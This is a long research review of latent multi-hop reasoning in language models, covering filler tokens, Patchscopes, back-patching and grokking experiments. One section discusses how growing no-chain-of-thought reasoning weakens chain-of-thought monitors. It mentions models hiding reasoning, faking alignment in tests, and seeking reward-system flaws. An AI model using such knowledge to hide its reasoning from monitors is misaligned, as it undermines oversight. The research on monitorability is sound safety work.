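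The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth state to join the union, where n is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod.

This design makes shortcuts unlikely because no ordinary text connects Pushkin with goldenrod. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which is so familiar that a model might hardly need to look up Andrew Johnson. Models had to answer immediately, and any words before the answer counted as an error.

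Some of the tests inserted filler tokens, which have no useful content, between the question and the answer. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The score given for GPT-4 is the highest it got across three conditions: with filler, with the question repeated five times, and with neither. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 did no better than guessing, and Opus 4 did only slightly better. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

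Missing knowledge does not explain the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first. But it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer the multi-hop questions immediately, so its compositionality gap was large.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt that listed every fact it might need. When the question and tables were repeated several times, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Following a chain is therefore much easier when the facts are in the prompt. The main difficulty seems to be recalling a fact from the weights partway through the computation. Models also did better at adding up several separate facts than at chaining the same number of facts, which fits this explanation.

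The Gemini 3 Pro results are less certain because Google doesn't offer a way to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of the model's reply, and he counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it, but he put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports that estimate, since a model that was writing out its steps should have solved many of those too.

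### Why meaningless tokens help

It is surprising that counting to 300 helps, because filler tokens don't let a chain of computation pass through more layers than the model has. The state at any position and layer depends only on lower layers, at that position and earlier ones. Fixed filler doesn't feed a result back into the first layer, as writing an intermediate answer such as "Texas" would.

Filler adds more positions at each layer. The model can look up different facts at different positions, or repeat the same lookup at several positions, and attention can then collect the results. If a model fails on two-hop questions because one of its lookups is unreliable, repeating that lookup could help even though the number of layers stays the same.

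*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to find the last letter of the capital of a given Indian state. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2.

On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to combine them.

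They then tested whether the model uses what is at those positions. They took pairs of questions with the same form but different people, such as someone's age at death plus 93, and copied the stored attention data for the filler positions from one run into the other (a form of activation patching). The source run's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, but it became the model's actual answer in only 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried some information specific to the question.

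Brauer and colleagues also tested systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% with filler. The intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths as without filler, but were spread over more positions. This pattern looked more like the model's usual single pass than like written reasoning. The task is the closest of theirs to a strict chain, but all the numbers come from the prompt. Less is known about how filler helps with a chain of stored facts.

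Filler may help partly because it changes how the model interprets the task, perhaps by suggesting that a careful answer is expected. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 kinds of filler on multiplication problems in Qwen3-235B. The benefit varied a lot with the kind of filler and with whether the prompt included worked examples, and some filler seemed to change the model's general behaviour. But Greenblatt found that changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's performance on maths problems. Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler placed before the question. This is what one would expect if the model uses filler positions to work on the question, because attention can't look ahead and positions before the question have no access to it.

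### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in use by September 2026, is much better than earlier models at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. One researcher wrote 24 new puzzles, most of them chains of facts, and gave each one to Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. One group of questions links the airport that serves a certain capital city, the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Each row below adds one more step at the start.

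| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| With "the longest river flowing through Ulm" in place of the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| With "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The researcher roughly estimated that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. The test was small and informal, and Astra may have skipped some steps. For example, replacing "the Danube" with a description of it had little effect on Astra's performance, possibly because Ulm and the Danube are so closely associated.

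Broader tests are consistent with this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The horizon for frontier models doubled roughly every year and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

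*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to measure it properly. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate for short-answer questions would have been 2.5 hours. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested Astra on maths problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only those that would take 6 minutes or less.

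The Redwood benchmarks include a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 got 63% on it and Astra got 100%. The researchers class this task as abstract reasoning rather than knowledge, so it may resemble Greenblatt's tables more than his trivia questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra improved so much. One suggestion is that it is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses this design but treats its use in Astra as a rumour. Looping would help with the ordering problem in particular, because a second pass through the earlier layers would give the model another chance to use a result that first appeared in a late layer.

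### What this means for monitoring written reasoning

AI companies oversee their agents partly by having another model read the agents' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can catch bad behaviour because companies training reasoning models mostly reward the final result and do not directly train the written reasoning. The reasoning may therefore reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

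A monitor of this kind has access only to what the model writes. If models could not combine even two facts internally, any complicated plan would have to appear in the text, and monitoring would be very reliable. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly to test whether models have this limit, and their result with Nadia and Scala rules it out. Models might still be able to hide only short chains of reasoning and have to write out long ones, but that was easier to believe before Astra, when the best models managed two or three hops.

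Trivia questions may also understate what models can do in the cases that matter for safety. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model looking for a flaw in its reward system, or pretending to be aligned during a test, might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Models chain facts from the prompt much more easily than facts from memory. On the other hand, a workable plan to evade oversight requires much more than a ten-step lookup. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing monitoring directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

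A model can also combine latent and written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model taking two hops per written step could reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length. A monitor would then see only every second result, even if everything the model wrote was accurate.

The companies and governments that do this monitoring expect it to get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve this reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.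 To help, it has worked out a specific version of opaque serial depth, a concept that Google DeepMind researchers introduced. The measure is a proxy for how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words.

Another option is to monitor the activations as well as the text. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to decode words at the filler positions, then had another language model pick out the intermediate results from those words. It recovered 82% to 94% of them, depending on the task and the model, without being told the right answers. Those tasks had clear intermediate values, such as a number or a city name, but a plan to deceive someone may be much harder to recognise in a list of words.

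## When in the layers each step happens

If a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, Texas, the bridge entity, should appear in an earlier layer than Austin. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found roughly this order in two-hop questions and argued that models often fail because the bridge entity appears too late to be useful. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that on longer chains the final answer sometimes appears before the first bridge entity. Both groups read the activations with the same tool, so its weaknesses affect both results.

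### Patchscopes

The logit lens gives scores only for single tokens and works poorly in early layers. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to get a description in ordinary language instead. It is a form of activation patching that uses two different prompts:

1. Run the model on the prompt of interest, such as the Dallas question, and save the activation at one token and one layer.
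2. Run the model on a second prompt that encourages it to describe something. The one that Biran and colleagues used gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. At some layer of this second run, replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue writing.

If the model then writes about Texas, the saved activation contained enough information to identify Texas. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a similar prompt to read Vicuna 13B's activations at the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Given activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. It described a royal title when given those from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself when given those from layer 6.

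The second prompt doesn't mention Dallas, so everything specific to Dallas has to come from the saved activation. But the layers after the patch still run, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that these layers can add information. Even if the activation represents only Dallas, the later layers could supply Texas and lead the model to write "a city in Texas". Patchscopes can therefore make a bridge entity such as Texas seem to appear in an earlier layer than it does.

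### The hop-by-hop account

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of the performer is" and to "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model still answered Yoko Ono.

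They then compared two groups of questions for each model. In the successes (172 to 656 questions), the model got both the first hop and the whole question right. In the failures (202 to 595 questions), it got both single facts right but the whole question wrong.

They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the end of the first-hop phrase ("Dallas") and for the answer at the last token of the prompt ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable in the successful cases.

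| Model | Layers | Bridge at end of first-hop phrase | Answer at last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

These averages leave out questions where Patchscopes never found the entity. It found the bridge in 46% to 75% of successes, depending on the model, and the answer in 71% to 86%.

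Biran and colleagues concluded that early layers find Texas at "Dallas", attention in the middle layers carries the information to "is", and later layers there find Austin. To check the middle step, they blocked attention from the first position to the second over seven layers at a time, and also looked for the bridge (here, Texas) at the last token in two other ways. In 78% to 97% of successful cases, at least one of the three tests was positive, which is a lenient standard.

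In three of the six models, however, the bridge first became readable at the last token later, on average, than the answer did (layer 18.2 against 16.9 in LLaMA 2 13B). This isn't what one would expect if Texas first arrived at "is" and the model then looked up Austin, but it doesn't rule out that order, because the two averages cover different questions. Perhaps information about Texas arrives in a form that Patchscopes can't read, or perhaps part of the second hop happens back at "Dallas".

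The failures partly supported the idea that timing matters. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures, three layers later than in successes. Information moved to the last token earlier, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2, so it often seems to have moved before the bridge appeared. The results for other models were less clear. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

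### A bridge that arrives too late

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the MLPs that map Texas to Austin are in layers 10 to 15. In this model, attention copies Texas to the last token three layers after Texas appears at the "Dallas" token.

| | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas appears at "Dallas" | layer 6 | layer 14 |
| Attention copies it to "is" | layer 9 | layer 17 |
| Layers that turn Texas into Austin | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 |
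| Result | Austin | Texas arrives two layers too late |

Biran and colleagues tested whether this ordering problem explains the failures, using a method they call back-patching. They saved an activation from a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. In the example, a researcher could save the state at "is" after layer 17 and put it back after layer 9. The representation of Texas would then pass through layers 10 to 15, and the model could retrieve Austin. The inserted state has already been through 17 layers and goes through another 23, so the computation in effect spans 40 layers instead of 32.

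They tried back-patching on the failures with many pairs of source and target layers, and counted an answer as correct if at least one pair produced it. By that rule, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which of the two tokens they patched. LLaMA 2 13B had the lowest rate and Pythia 6.9B the highest. The successes stayed at 100% by the same rule, but this doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, because a particular pair could have ruined many of those answers without affecting the score.

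Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier tested a related repair on only 46 questions. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they took the activation at the end of the phrase describing the company and inserted it just before that phrase. The model could then use it in the second hop almost as if the prompt had named Microsoft. Patching raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. They also counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked.

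### Could the repairs be luck?

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source layer is later than the target layer. Suppose that inserting an activation disturbs the model at random, and that each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident. If the pairs were independent, the share of failures with at least one accidental repair would be:

1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real pairs are not independent and fewer questions would be repaired by chance than calculated. Even so, a rate of 32% to 66% is hard to interpret without a control.

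When Biran and colleagues patched the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, late source layers and early target layers worked best, as their explanation predicts. *Auto-Patching* (2025) found that when the source and target were five layers apart, accuracy was highest with source layers around 10 to 12. Patterns like these are some evidence that the successes weren't pure luck, but patching an early layer also disturbs more of the computation, which could itself change more answers.

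As one control, researchers could choose a pair of layers on one set of questions and test it on another, so that each new question gets only one try. As a second control, they could insert an activation from an unrelated question. If that repaired just as many answers, the repairs would not depend on the activation's content. Biran and colleagues report neither control and leave the choice of layers to future work.

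In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) ran both controls on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. The questions involved counting forward from a day of the week. The model answered 96% of one-step questions correctly and 36% of two-step questions. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers on the two-step questions and retested the two best. The control inserted the activation from a question with a different answer. The table gives the real patch's advantage over the control, in percentage points.

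| Source and target layers | First run | Second run | Third run, original questions | Third run, new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 13 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 19 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second hop happens. The first pair beat the control every time, so its effect may be real. But in the first two runs the control scored 29% to 36% and the real patches only 33% to 40%, so most of the right answers did not depend on the patch's contents. These results come from one small model doing weekday arithmetic, and the larger models that Biran and colleagues tested on stored facts might behave differently.

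Giving the model the bridge at a chosen layer tests the timing more directly. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) saved the activation from a model reading an entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Texas", then inserted it into a two-hop question at the end of the first-hop phrase. This worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and in layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% achieved when the question named the entity. Inserting the activation in late layers failed.

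On questions phrased as sentences to complete, supplying the bridge raised the accuracy of unedited models by 13 to 17 points, including from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, Shi also supplied the wrong entity in models fine-tuned on new facts. The correct entity gave 35% to 55% accuracy, while the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the content of the patch clearly mattered in this experiment.

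This is better evidence than back-patching provides that a bridge can arrive too late. It doesn't show how often lateness causes real failures, because Shi supplied a clean copy of the bridge, and a model's own copy might be incomplete or weak as well as late.

Some researchers have tried building a second pass into the network. In *Back Attention* (2025), early layers can attend to the states that later layers produced in a first pass. A one-layer transformer with this addition and an ordinary two-layer transformer both learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer. Looped models are another way to add passes, and *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies how their later passes redirect two-hop retrieval.

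### Answers that appear before the bridge

The hop-by-hop account makes a stronger prediction about longer chains. If each hop has its own group of layers, the model computes

e₁ = F₁(e₀, r₁), then e₂ = F₂(e₁, r₂), and so on up to eₖ,

where each F stands for a later group of layers than the one before. The answer eₖ should not be readable until the model has found every bridge.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of two to four hops. They kept only the questions for which a model got both the whole chain and each individual fact right. They then used Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes procedure to find the earliest layer, on average, at which each entity was readable.

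| Model and hops | Questions | First bridge, at subject | Answer, at last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, two hops | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, three hops | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, four hops | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared in Llama 3 more than a layer before the first bridge, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared about half a layer after the first bridge but well before the second, which appeared at the subject at layer 7.41. GPT-J's averages show no inversion on four-hop questions, but they come from only 42 questions.

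For two-hop questions, the averages are in the expected order in both models, but individual questions vary a lot. Liu and colleagues looked at the Llama 3 questions for which both the first bridge and the answer were readable at some layer. The answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. If the readings are right, more than a third of these two-hop questions contradict the hop-by-hop account, even though the two-hop averages support it.

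### The recall-and-extract account

To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that models start recalling facts for the next hop before finishing the current one. In their extension of Geva and colleagues' account of a single hop, early recall covers facts for several hops at once, and attention then extracts the answer. By the time the model reaches the last token of the Dallas question, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" may already have made Austin likely, even if Texas isn't yet readable anywhere.

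On this account the model can reach an answer by several routes at once. If the less important ones are left out, the probability of a correct answer is roughly

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step route) × p₁p₂…pₖ + P(direct route) × d

where p₁ to pₖ are the chances of getting each hop right and d is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose the step-by-step route has a weight of 0.7 and the direct route 0.3, each hop succeeds 80% of the time, and direct recall succeeds 30% of the time. The result is then:

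- with two hops, 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.448 + 0.09 = 0.538
- with four hops, 0.7 × 0.8⁴ + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.287 + 0.09 = 0.377

The direct route produces 17% of the correct answers for two-hop chains and 24% for four-hop chains. Longer chains should therefore show more signs of direct recall, as they seem to in Llama 3.

The account also explains back-patching differently. A late activation may already contain hints of the answer, and moving it to an early layer could strengthen recall of that answer. If so, correcting an answer by back-patching doesn't show that the second hop started too late.

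Liu and colleagues then tested whether the early signals affect the output. They added noise to the subject in one run, inserted a single activation from that run into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than those at the subject. This is a problem for the account because the clearest inversion occurs in Llama 3, where the answer may be readable early without much influence on the output.

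The account is also hard to prove wrong because it allows for a step-by-step route, a direct route and any mixture of the two, so almost any order of entities would fit. It would be a stronger theory if it predicted which questions use which route.

### Shortcuts and lucky guesses

Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or the first relation, but Liu and colleagues did not. They required the model to know each fact in a question, but a model can know all the facts and still answer by association. Because they kept only correct answers, the model may have used such a shortcut on many of their four-hop questions.

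Llama 3 8B probably answered some four-hop MQuAKE questions without chaining all four facts. It knew all the single facts for 672 of these questions and answered 275 of them (41%) correctly. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), much newer models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered questions built from Wikidata facts that they knew, with reasoning turned off. They got 37% to 64% right with two hops but no more than 12% with four or more, in line with Greenblatt's results. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to be much better than these at real four-step chaining.

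If so, inversion on these questions may only be a sign that the model is using a shortcut. That would still be a useful finding, but it would not show that models find the answer first when they have to go through the bridges.

Patchscopes could also find an answer by guessing. In the procedure that Biran and colleagues describe, researchers patch an activation into every layer of the second prompt and generate three continuations each time. For a 32-layer model, that is 96 continuations per source layer. Suppose each one has a 1 in 500 chance of naming the right entity by accident, perhaps because it is a well-known country. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one hit per source layer is about 17%:

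1 − (499/500)⁹⁶ ≈ 0.17

The first accidental hit would then come at around layer 6 on average, not far from the layers that Liu and colleagues report for bridges and four-hop answers. An average earliest layer is very sensitive to this kind of error, because a single accidental hit is enough to set the earliest layer for an example.

Liu and colleagues recognise that activations from early layers can produce random text that happens to mention a common country or city. To check for this, they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the original question. The inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they ranked outputs across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they ranked them separately for each question. A plausible guess could still pass this filter. A more informative check would count how often the same layer produces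 the answer to a different question of the same type.

Guessing is less of a problem for the two-hop averages. Biran and colleagues found the answer 4 to 9 layers after the bridge in all six models, and lucky guesses would tend to make the answer appear earlier.

Another approach measures which entity an activation affects instead of which one it seems to contain. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) compares runs that differ in only one entity of the chain, such as the second bridge, and patches activations from one run into the other. If a patch changes the answer, the patched activation must carry something related to that entity. Such pairs of runs are easier to build from invented facts than from real ones. Liu and colleagues note that models trained on synthetic chains tend to show a hop-by-hop pattern in such tests, but that ordinary pretrained models may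 work differently.

### Do longer chains use later layers?

If every hop needs its own layers, questions with more hops should depend more on the later part of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed later computation. They then combined the effects into a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

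d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. If layers 10 and 20 are the only ones that matter and matter equally, d is 15. If layer 20 matters three times as much as layer 10, d is 17.5.

The score did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE questions or with the difficulty of maths problems. In other tests, layers in the second half of the network had little effect on later tokens and mostly refined the prediction for the current one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't break a problem into parts and solve them in successive layers.

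This evidence counts against a simple version of the hop-by-hop account, but it isn't strong. There were only 20 questions for each number of hops. The score also measures how a layer affects later tokens, so if the last hop happens at the final token of the prompt and the model then immediately outputs the answer, much of that work could be missing from the score.

### How many layers k hops need

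A transformer can sometimes follow a chain of k hops with fewer than k layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which a transformer follows links within its prompt. For the first hop, it finds the previous occurrence of the last letter and moves to the letter after it. It then does the same from the new position. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the "b" before that is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

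They proved that a transformer can make k such hops with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four hops need four layers, eight hops need five, and 16 hops need six.

A model can follow a chain in fewer layers than the chain has hops by working on several parts of it at once. Take the chain A → B → C → D → E. After an initial step, each letter's position holds the letter one hop ahead. In the next layer, A's position reads C from B's position, while C's position reads E from D's position. One layer later, A's position reads E from C's position, which completes four hops. Each further layer doubles the distance.

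In this scheme, A's position holds B, C and E in turn, but never D. A researcher who looked there for every bridge would miss D, even though the model followed the chain correctly. So a missing bridge doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The scheme doesn't explain layer-order inversion, though, because E still reaches A's position last.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 hops. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, close to the formula, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. They proved that depth has to grow at least in proportion to log k for models that are narrow relative to the length of the chain. That result depends on an unproven conjecture in distributed computing that a network of machines with limited memory can't quickly tell one large loop from two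 loops half its size.

The formula assumes that the links are in the prompt, so each link has its own position. There, the model can combine the link with the next one before determining whether the chain includes it. The proof also assumes that the MLPs and the parts that control attention can compute any function, and that the activations have limited numerical precision.

Facts stored in the weights are different. In the Dallas question, no token stands for Texas, so the model has no position where it could prepare the link from Texas to Austin in advance. Unless it stores combined relations, which requires the amount of memory that Ravfogel and colleagues calculated, it has to look up one fact after another. The number of layers would then grow in proportion to k, as in the hop-by-hop account, with or without filler tokens.

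Even when the prompt contains every fact, the formula describes only what a transformer could do, which may differ from what it learns to do. The models in *ImplicitHop* got at least 94% right on chains of up to three hops when the prompt stated the facts under invented names. With six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29%, and the DeepSeek and Nemotron models fell to chance. The formula gives four layers for six hops, and these models have dozens, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. Training seems to matter too. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models used more of their layers for later steps, unlike the large pretrained models the team had studied.

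## Small transformers trained on invented facts

A large model fine-tuned on invented facts was also trained on a great deal of other text, which researchers can't fully check. They can rule out memorisation by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts alone. They then know every sentence in the training data and can test the model on questions whose answers appear nowhere in it. If the facts are random, the model can't make an educated guess either.

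Small transformers learn to combine two facts in these experiments, but usually only if the second fact appeared as a second hop in training.

### Composition after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that much of the later work copies. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. Each entity and relation is a single token. The model receives each fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity. A two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations, and the model has to supply the final entity.

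The researchers trained the model on all 40,000 facts, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of them (the "combined facts"). The model saw the other 5% (the "isolated facts") only on their own.

An 8-layer transformer answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps, but until then its accuracy on new questions about combined facts had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions was close to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions about isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

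More data didn't speed up grokking, but a higher ratio of two-hop questions to single facts did. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had even finished fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the 38,000 combined facts give 273,600 two-hop training questions. Memorising every answer then takes

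40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 stored items,

while chaining needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

To chain two facts, the model needs copies of facts in both its lower and upper layers, because it must find the bridge entity that links the two facts before it can look up the second one. Wang and colleagues used causal tracing and the logit lens and found that the lower layers look up the bridge entity, which is readable at the first relation's position by layer 5. The upper layers then combine it with the second relation to find the answer. Training favors storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers if the fact appears in two-hop examples, but not if it appears only on its own.

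The bridge was readable at layer 5 even at the start of grokking, when it had very little effect on the answer. During grokking, the model mostly developed the second hop. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) partly disagrees, reporting that models follow the same path on combined facts before and after grokking. But its models share weights between layers, so the two results may not conflict.

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare two entities, for example by age. This task also takes two facts, but the model succeeded on it even with isolated facts. It looked up both ages in the same lower layers, at different positions, and then compared them. The earlier failure therefore came from having to look up one fact after another, not from learning the isolated facts badly or being unable to handle two facts at once.

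### Four kinds of two-hop question

In the original experiment, both facts in a failed question were isolated, so it wasn't clear which one caused the failure. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) introduced tests that mix the two kinds of fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zili Zhang and colleagues used these tests on an 8-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps, again with 40,000 facts and a 95:5 split.

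| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | Combined | about 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% |

Whether the model fails depends only on how training presented the second-hop fact. Suppose training stated that Dallas is in Texas only on its own, but combined "the capital of Texas is Austin" with facts about other Texan cities. The model could usually still get from Dallas to Austin. If training instead combined the Dallas fact with other facts about Texas, but stated the capital only on its own, the model would fail.

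To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined the bridge entity's representation at layer 5. Their entities were meaningless tokens, but an equivalent test with real names could ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The test replaces the layer-5 state at the first relation with the state from a single fact that also leads to Texas, such as "Houston is in Texas." If the model still answers Austin, its upper layers treat the two representations of Texas as interchangeable.

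Early in training, these swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps from combined facts started to work first, around when the model began to answer new questions made only of combined facts. Swaps from isolated facts started to work later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first hop. Random noise in the same place also made the answer wrong, so the model was using that state.

The matching curves are weaker evidence than they seem. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the first relation doesn't depend on the second relation. Inserting a state from an isolated fact therefore produces almost the same computation as asking a question with an isolated first hop, so the test's design nearly guarantees that the two success rates rise together. Still, the test shows that the second hop works from the state at layer 5, whichever fact produced it.

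To test what the upper layers do, the researchers then fitted a linear map from the layer-5 state at the last relation to the final layer's state at the same position. For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect, which suggests that the model has already computed the answer by layer 5 and only has to convert it into an output. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse.

The attention-blocking test is more convincing than the poor linear fit, which can have many causes. Blocking attention from the relation's position to the entity in layers 6 to 8 hardly changed accuracy on single facts. On two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation's position to the first in the same layers reduced accuracy almost to zero.

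Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to output an answer that has already formed. In a two-hop question, the same layers have to retrieve the answer using the bridge entity, which they learn to do only for facts that were second hops in training. This agrees with the earlier explanation that the upper layers have no copy of the isolated facts, and it explains why training on those facts doesn't create one.

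### People who never appear in combined text

Strings of tokens are very unlike ordinary text, so the artificial format might have caused the failure. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

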